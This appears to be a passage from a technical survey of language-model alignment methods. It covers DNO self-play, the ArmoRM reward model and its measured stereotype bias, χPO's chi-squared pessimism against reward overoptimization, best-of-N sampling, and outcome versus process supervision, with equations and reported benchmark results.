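Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a contest between identical answers counts as half a win. A beats B and ties with itself, so its reward is $0.25+0.5\times0.5=0.5$. B beats C, so it gets $0.25+0.25\times0.5=0.375$, and C beats A, so it gets $0.5+0.25\times0.5=0.625$. With $\eta=1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$ and rescaling gives a next policy of about 0.50, 0.22 and 0.28. C gains because it beats A, the most common answer.

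The exact update always beats the policy it replaces, or at least ties with it. It maximizes $P(\pi\succ\pi_t)$ minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_t$, and keeping the old policy would already achieve exactly 1/2. Therefore

$$P(\pi^\star_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

In the example, the new policy wins 50.8% of contests against the old one, and the bound guarantees at least 50.4%. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but the guarantee compares each policy only with its immediate predecessor. When preferences are cyclic, each policy can beat the one before it without any overall progress. The new policy in the example is slightly farther from equal thirds than the old one. As C becomes common, B will start to gain, and then A, so the policy circles the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues proved that a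 uniform mixture of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, and the theoretical version of DNO returns that mixture.

A language model cannot apply the formula directly, because it would need a reward for every possible response. DNO turns the update into a regression on pairs. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, define

$$z=\sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1)-r_t(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \Delta_\pi=\ell_\pi(y_1)-\ell_\pi(y_2),\qquad \ell_\pi(y)=\eta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\big),$$

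and choose the policy that minimizes the average of $-z\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)$. The exact update achieves the minimum, because its $\Delta_\pi$ equals the difference in rewards. If $z$ were always 1, this would be the DPO loss with the current policy as reference. The target $z$ is different from the result of a direct contest, though. In the example the judge always prefers B to C, yet the target favours C with 56%, because C does better against the current policy as a whole.

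Theorem 1 bounds how far the learned policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is from the exact update. With $N$ pairs and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1},\pi^\star_{t+1}\big)^2\Big]\le O\left(\frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. Quadrupling the number of training pairs halves the typical distance. The theorem assumes that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the exact updates, and that the log-ratio between any policy in the class and the current policy is at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. The coefficient $C_t$, a form of concentrability, compares the learned policy's average squared error on responses from the exact and learned policies with its error on the training pairs.

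This gives a reason to train on the current policy's own responses, since one iteration should not move the policy far. It does not solve the exploration problem that XPO addresses. The theorem covers only one iteration. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors to add to those of the exact method over many iterations, but do not prove it.

### The practical version

Computing $r_t$ exactly would require the judge's preferences over everything the policy might write. For their experiments, Rosset and colleagues replaced it with a procedure close to iterative DPO:

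1. Draw five responses to each prompt from the current policy, and add an answer from a stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4-Turbo.
2. Have GPT-4-Turbo rate all six side by side on a six-point scale.
3. Keep pairs in which the winner scores at least 5 and the loser at least two points less. One point is enough if the winner came from the model in training.
4. Minimize the DPO loss on these pairs, with the current policy as reference, and mix in some pairs from earlier iterations.

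The third step, keeping only clear wins, has a theoretical motive. DPO treats every recorded winner as certain, but win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target $z$ can never exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. Multiplying the rewards and $\eta$ by the same number brings the targets closer to 1 without changing the exact update, but the theorem then requires more data. With only clear wins, a smaller multiplier is enough.

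Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* why the guarantees do not apply to this procedure. It uses a few samples and an AI model's ratings instead of exact win rates, filters the pairs, and reuses old ones. It also returns a single policy, while the convergence result is for the mixture. A two-point gap in ratings also does not necessarily mean a large gap in win rate.

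The experiments also depart from the original motive, because the judge gives each response a number, and numbers on one scale cannot form a cycle. Rosset and colleagues defend the ratings as a best-effort substitute for general preferences, since the judge sees all the candidates together. Even so, any success of the practical version would be little evidence about whether cyclic preferences matter in practice.

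### What DNO achieved

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how often it beat GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. They reported a rise from 7% to 33% after six iterations on about 600,000 prompts, but the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is corrected for length. The raw rate rose from 6.99% to 34.38%, and the corrected rate from 10.76% to 33.05%. The corrected comparison is fairer because the average answer more than doubled in length, from 1,174 to 2,683 characters. Its gain of 22 points is still large, but the score on MT-Bench barely moved, from 6.88 to 6.97.

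A smaller experiment compared methods on the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. DNO reached a length-corrected win rate of 22.6%, offline DPO reached 19.5%, and a method that always counted the teacher's answer as the winner reached 16.2%. By the last round, the judge often preferred the model's own answers to the teacher's, and that method mislabelled all such pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six reasoning and knowledge tests rose slightly.

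Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, re-implemented the practical version from its description. They ran the experiments in 2024 and published them in 2026, using GPT-4o for the teacher's answers and the ratings. After three iterations on UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Their offline DPO runs reached 37.0% and 7.1%, respectively. The gains therefore do not depend on the original model or the original team's code.

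They also removed parts of the method in a separate set of Llama runs:

| Version | Length-corrected win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

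The last version started from a different checkpoint. A matching run with earlier pairs reached 44.9%, so the drop for that version is about 10 points. Every part seems to matter by the length-corrected measure, but most of the differences nearly disappear in the raw win rates. The full method also wrote the longest answers, and Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the correction works at such lengths. Varying the number of samples from one to seven moved the length-corrected result by at most 2.1 points. Varying the minimum margin from one to five moved it by at most 2.4 points, so the experiment gives little support to the theoretical argument for large margins.

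Each result comes from a single training run, and GPT-4o was the teacher, rater, opponent and final judge. Language models tend to favour text that resembles their own, so part of the gain may reflect answers that sound more like GPT-4o. The smaller Llama kept 62% of its gain when Llama 3.1 70B did the rating instead, and Mistral kept 82% when Mistral Large did. GPT-4o remained the final judge in both cases. In the main runs, answers also grew longer, with Mistral's going from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Tsai and colleagues did not test cyclic preferences either, so the evidence supports repeated training on fresh, carefully selected pairs more than giving up the single score.

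### ArmoRM and its separate ratings

A single score also doesn't show why an answer received it. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, a policy trained against it will write long answers. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which Xie co-authored, proposed breaking the score into parts. If people could see that 60% of a score came from length, they could notice the bias and remove it.

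Their model, ArmoRM, learns from ratings on fixed scales. Many preference datasets begin as such ratings, and turning them into pairs loses information, because scores of 1 and 5 produce the same label as scores of 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3-8B and trained a linear layer on top to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets. The ratings include helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability.

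A second, small network, the gating network, reads the prompt and assigns each rating a weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so a weighted average would favour long answers whatever the weights. ArmoRM therefore corrects each rating first:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}},\qquad R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight and $\lambda_i$ makes the corrected rating uncorrelated with the verbosity rating on UltraFeedback. A policy trained against ArmoRM may write quite different responses from those in UltraFeedback, and the correction need not hold for them.

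In an invented example with only two qualities, one answer has corrected ratings of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and another has 0.6 and 0.9. For a mathematics question, the gating network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so the first answer wins by 0.85 to 0.63. For a question about dangerous chemicals, it might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the second answer wins by 0.81 to 0.55.

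Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the model still outputs one number per response. It therefore cannot represent the cycle of A, B and C, even if it rates accuracy, clarity and brevity perfectly. With equal weights and evenly spaced ratings, all three answers would tie.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. In June 2024, ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0, close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion. GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 84.2, and the model that ArmoRM builds on scored 83.6. These scores don't separate the effect of ArmoRM's design from that of the added rating data.

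RewardBench has since lost much of its value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that the best models exceed 95%, and that GPT-4 chose the correct answers for some of the hard chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences (*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025)). ArmoRM may have benefited, since GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested ArmoRM on seven benchmarks alongside their own 8-billion-parameter models, which give a single score:

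| Benchmark | ArmoRM (2024) | Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | Best Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 93.1 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 64.7 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 62.9 | 83.4 |
| Average of all seven | 67.4 | 69.1 | 88.6 |

In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a model. ArmoRM scored higher on RM-Bench than the older Skywork model. On the hardest pairs it scored 55.8% to Skywork's 49.3%, but 55.8% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The newest Skywork model uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, with 26 million carefully selected pairs and further pairs whose labels Liu and colleagues had reversed. Better data has improved accuracy on these tests far more than splitting the score into several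 ratings has.

Splitting the score into several ratings was mainly meant to make it interpretable, and this has only partly worked. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits ArmoRM with an improvement but points out that ArmoRM explains a score only in terms of qualities chosen in advance. The ratings also come from a neural network, so people can learn from the label "helpfulness" what a rating should predict, but not which features of a response produce it.

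In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that different internal components of ArmoRM contributed most to judgments of different qualities, while a single-score Skywork model used largely the same ones throughout. This fits the models' designs, but in a test on one pair of responses per quality, the components that appeared to contribute most were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. In probes of two or three pairs each, ArmoRM was almost neutral about length and favoured a confident tone and heavier formatting. These samples are too small to establish a bias, but a larger test should check for the same patterns.

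*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) gives stronger evidence of a hidden preference. It examines five reward models in depth, including ArmoRM, one of the two most downloaded in the paper's pool as of July 2026. On WinoGender, which changes only the gendered words in a sentence, ArmoRM was almost perfectly neutral. On StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text, it scored the gender-stereotypical continuation higher in about two thirds of 242 pairs, the strongest such tendency of the five. None of ArmoRM's 19 ratings measures stereotyping separately, so a user who inspected them could not directly see this preference.

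## What can be learned from flawed reward estimates and from final outcomes alone?

Hidden preferences like the one in ArmoRM matter because training searches for responses with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. If the search goes far enough, the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. This can also happen with DPO, whose log-ratios serve as reward estimates.

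KL regularization is supposed to prevent overoptimization by keeping the policy near the reference policy, where the reward estimates are most reliable. Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak to do this.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and training moves all the probability to that answer. The KL divergence is then $\log 100\approx4.6$. Another way to measure the move is the average probability ratio,

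$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is 100 here. For an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is still only 13.8, while $C^\pi$ is a million.

$C^\pi$ is the more relevant number because it limits how much the error of a reward estimate can grow when the policy changes. If $\Delta(y)$ is the error on response $y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

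$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}|\Delta(y)|\le\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta(y)^2\big]}.$$

If the typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's responses is 0.05, the error on the 1% answer could be as large as 0.5, because an error of that size on one answer in a hundred would produce the full 0.05 by itself. A penalty of 4.6 is far too small to reflect this risk.

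Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$. This is a form of pessimism, since the penalty is larger when the data provide less support for a policy's estimated reward.

### How χPO changes the DPO loss

Like DPO, their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), needs no separate reward model. Write $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ for the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the winning and losing responses. For one preference pair, the two losses are

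$$\text{DPO:}\quad -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_+-\beta\log\rho_-\big),$$

$$\text{χPO:}\quad -\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta(\rho_++\log\rho_+)-\beta(\rho_-+\log\rho_-)\big]\Big).$$

The main change is replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$. The true scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the clip keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$.

χPO requires a much larger score difference than DPO to justify a large increase in a response's probability. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, one answer keeps its reference probability, and another becomes 100 times more likely. The corresponding score difference is $0.1\times\log100\approx0.46$ under DPO and about 10.4 under χPO. More generally, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, but under χPO's penalty the limit is of order $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. With $R_{\max}=1$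 and $\beta=0.1$, these are about 22,000 and 11.

χPO keeps the logarithm because it comes from a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. With a chi-squared penalty alone, some probabilities can be exactly zero, and the formula that turns a policy into a reward estimate then fails. Huang and colleagues prove that the χPO policy maximizes its own implied reward minus both penalties, so the method remains pessimistic without a reward model.

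They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and a bad answer otherwise, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. The safe answer scores 1/2 and the bad one 0. One rare answer scores 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. There is a substantial chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrong.

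With $n=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and a wrong guess, DPO gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and the safe answer 40%. χPO gives the rare answer 3% of the time and the safe answer 93%. A larger $\beta$ helps DPO, but its average score stays at least 0.08 below that of always giving the safe answer. With $\beta=0.1$, χPO is only 0.03 below. Several groups had noticed in practice that DPO can make the preferred responses in its training data less likely. This also happens in the example, where the safe answer wins its recorded comparisons but its probability falls from 50% to 40%.

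Several groups had tried to add pessimism to DPO with a term that raises the probability of reference responses, the reverse of XPO's exploration term. Huang and colleagues show that this method fails on the same example. The method's existing guarantees assume a convex policy class, which is unrealistic for language models.

### What χPO guarantees

The main theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class $\Pi$ that contains the best policy under χPO's penalty. It also assumes that the implied scores of two responses never differ by more than $V_{\max}$. For any comparison policy $\pi^\star$, a suitable $\beta$ then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

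$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true score, without a penalty. χPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, as in Bellman-consistent pessimism, whereas DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every policy in the class. χPO can therefore compete with a good policy that the data cover well, even when other policies mistakenly look better.

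The right $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^\star}$, which is unknown in practice. With a default $\beta$, the $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$ in the bound becomes $C^{\pi^\star}$, so for the 1% answer the factor rises from 10 to 100. The bound also has the same exponential factor as XPO's. SE-POPO avoids that factor by choosing which responses to compare, which a method that learns from fixed data can't do.

Pessimism also gives weaker guarantees without the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover an equilibrium policy well, since the policy is never more than twice as likely to give an answer as the data are to contain it. Yet every algorithm stays a fixed distance from equilibrium in at least one of the problems, however much data it has. Confirming that a policy is an equilibrium requires knowing that no other answer beats it,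 and the data may lack the answers that would. An iterative version of χPO works if every policy has a nearly best opponent that the data cover.

### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
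|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With a standard setting for DPO, $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch, the two methods perform about equally well. DPO gets much worse with longer training or a weaker penalty, while χPO usually doesn't. But the same $\beta$ means a stronger total penalty in χPO, so some of the difference within each row is expected. The two methods' best results differ by only 0.7 points. χPO's benefit in this test is that a poor choice of settings does less damage. That is useful, but a test of a small model on one task can't show how much it would matter for large models.

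### Other uses of pessimism

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni et al., 2024), co-authored by Xie and released shortly before χPO, adapts ATAC to preference data. Its critic chooses rewards that fit the recorded preferences while minimizing the current policy's average advantage over reference responses. This is ATAC's relative pessimism with the fit to preferences replacing the Bellman error, and it also needs coverage of only the optimal policy. In one run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 64.5 on six tests against DPO's 62.0, but it used a modified loss that the paper's theorem does not cover. The χPO paper lists it among methods that developers cannot implement faithfully.

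Overoptimization can also occur without training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this method. Xie was not involved, but three of his χPO co-authors were. Increasing $N$ raises the chance of getting a good response, but also the chance that the reward model badly overrates one of the responses. If the reward model's typical error is $\varepsilon$, the loss from such mistakes can grow in proportion to $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. Even with the best $N$, the total loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas a loss of order $\varepsilon$ is achievable when coverage is good.

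Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty while the model is answering. It uses the sampled scores to calculate how much more likely each response should become, then accepts or rejects new responses accordingly. Since $\beta$ controls the pessimism separately from $N$, the guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not decline this way.

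### Is feedback on every step necessary?

Feedback can also be limited to the finished response, an approach called outcome supervision. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, which can show where a long solution went wrong, but the labels are expensive. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of mathematical solutions and trained a verifier, a model that judges solutions, on the results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

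Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome supervision needs fundamentally more data. They consider a fixed dataset of trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions, each with only its total reward $R$. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

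It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in a second part of the data, and any offline algorithm designed for process supervision can take over. If the class $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function, the error in any policy's estimated value satisfies, up to a constant,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

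$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ is the concentrability of $\pi$ at the level of single steps. A simpler argument would use the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. In the earlier example of 20 coin flips, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 2, and the trajectory ratio is about a million. Ignoring constants, the amount of data needed scales with $H^3C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, which is 16,000 here, instead of with the trajectory ratio. For 40 flips, $H^3C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 128,000, and the trajectory ratio is about a trillion.

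When errors in the step rewards cancel throughout the data, they can also cancel under another policy. Suppose a task has two ways to start, A and B, that lead to the same middle state, and two ways to finish, C and D. If $\hat r$ overestimates A by 1 and underestimates C by 1, the total for A followed by C is still right. But the data also contain A followed by D and B followed by C. Those totals will be wrong unless $\hat r$ also underestimates D by 1 and overestimates B by 1, in which case the errors cancel in every combination.

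The general proof uses the same idea. Given the current state, what happened before is independent of what happens next. If the data often visit a state and the total errors are small, neither the error before it nor the error after it can vary much. States where these errors vary a lot must therefore be rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often. The proof accounts for the change of policy at individual steps, without multiplying probability ratios over a whole trajectory.

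The simplest version of the result requires coverage of every policy in the class, but a pessimistic version requires coverage of only the optimal policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

That conclusion needs two qualifications for language models. First, if each token is a step, the state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Step-level coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory-level coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they apply their result to DPO. The exponential saving therefore disappears in this setting, although it can still apply to tasks such as robotics. Second, the theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. A check of the final answer may not equal that sum, because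 a solution can contain a serious mistake and still end correctly. Human step labels such as those of Lightman and colleagues can therefore provide information that final answers lack.

### Which step rewards can outcomes provide?

Developers can also generate step rewards automatically. From a given step, a policy $\mu$ completes the solution many times, and the share of correct results estimates $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the expected final reward after that step. Jia and colleagues show that these values can be misleading when used directly as rewards, while the advantage function is safe:

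$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s),$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of continuing with $\mu$ from state $s$. The advantage measures how much a step improves on what $\mu$ would do on average.

Suppose a solver first chooses between two approaches. The routine approach always gives a final reward of 0.8. The difficult approach gives 1 if the next step is right and 0 if it is wrong. $\mu$ makes every choice at random.

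| Approach | True reward | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.8 | $0.8+0.8=1.6$ | $0.15+0=0.15$ |
| Difficult, with the right next step | 1.0 | $0.5+1.0=1.5$ | $-0.15+0.5=0.35$ |

Training on $Q^\mu$ would favour the routine approach, because adding up the values counts the same future reward twice. The advantages add up to the true reward minus the value of $\mu$ at the start, which is 0.65 here. That value is the same for every policy, so maximizing the sum of the advantages gives the same best policy as maximizing the true reward. This holds for any $\mu$, even a poor one, provided its advantages are estimated accurately on the steps that good policies take.

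### Exploring with outcome feedback

Jia and colleagues left open what happens when the learner collects its own data. The same three researchers, with Fan Chen, gave an optimistic algorithm for this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Assuming realizability, completeness and function classes described by about $d$ parameters, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy after roughly $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is coverability. That is only about $H$ times as many as GOLF needs with a reward at every step.

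The learner has to choose its reward estimates and value functions together. If it fitted the rewards first, as the offline method does, a wrong estimate could keep it in a region where new data never reveal the mistake.

The same paper proves that learning from outcome feedback can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. It describes a family of two-step problems in which the learner already knows how actions change the state, and rewards depend on $d$ features in a fairly simple way. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards, but if the learner sees only the total reward, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$. Learning from totals is like searching for an unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space when almost every guess gives the same reward.

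This is consistent with the earlier result because Jia and colleagues assume that the data cover the relevant states and actions. Under that assumption, outcomes are nearly as informative as step rewards. In the hard problems, a learner with step rewards succeeds without good coverage, because the simple form of each reward lets it draw conclusions about actions it has never tried. Adding the rewards together can destroy that form, so a learner that sees only the total may be unable to draw the same conclusions.

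### Training reasoning models

When transitions are deterministic, as they are for text, Chen, Jia and colleagues found a simpler method that doesn't need completeness. For a candidate value function $f$, write $V_f(s)$ for its highest value in state $s$, with $V_f=0$ after the last step. The loss is

$$\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H\big[f(s_h,a_h)-V_f(s_{h+1})\big]-R\Big)^2.$$

Each bracket is the reward that $f$ implies for one step, and the brackets should sum to the observed outcome. The algorithm adds optimism to this loss to make the learner explore.

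Xie and four co-authors brought the idea to reasoning models in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM; Yuan, Chen et al., 2025). TBRM treats the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, as the value function. It needs only one response per prompt and no second network to estimate values. The researchers proved that TBRM approaches the best KL-regularized policy even with data from other policies. They also reported better results on mathematical benchmarks than PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, with similar or less computation.

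*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on TBRM and says its trajectory-level loss avoids the double sampling problem. When the next state is random, removing its noise from a squared Bellman error requires two independent samples of that state. Text generation doesn't have this noise. The more important benefit of summing over a trajectory is that the loss needs only the final reward.

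TBRM's results suggest that better algorithms can learn more from outcomes, but they compare algorithms rather than measure what step-level feedback would add. Other evidence is mixed. Jia and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned directly from outcomes, as a sign that step labels may not be essential. Lightman and colleagues found a gain from step labels, but for a verifier that judges finished solutions, which is a different task from training the model that writes them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also studies verifiers, and notes that despite such gains, there had been no complete theory of when process supervision helps.
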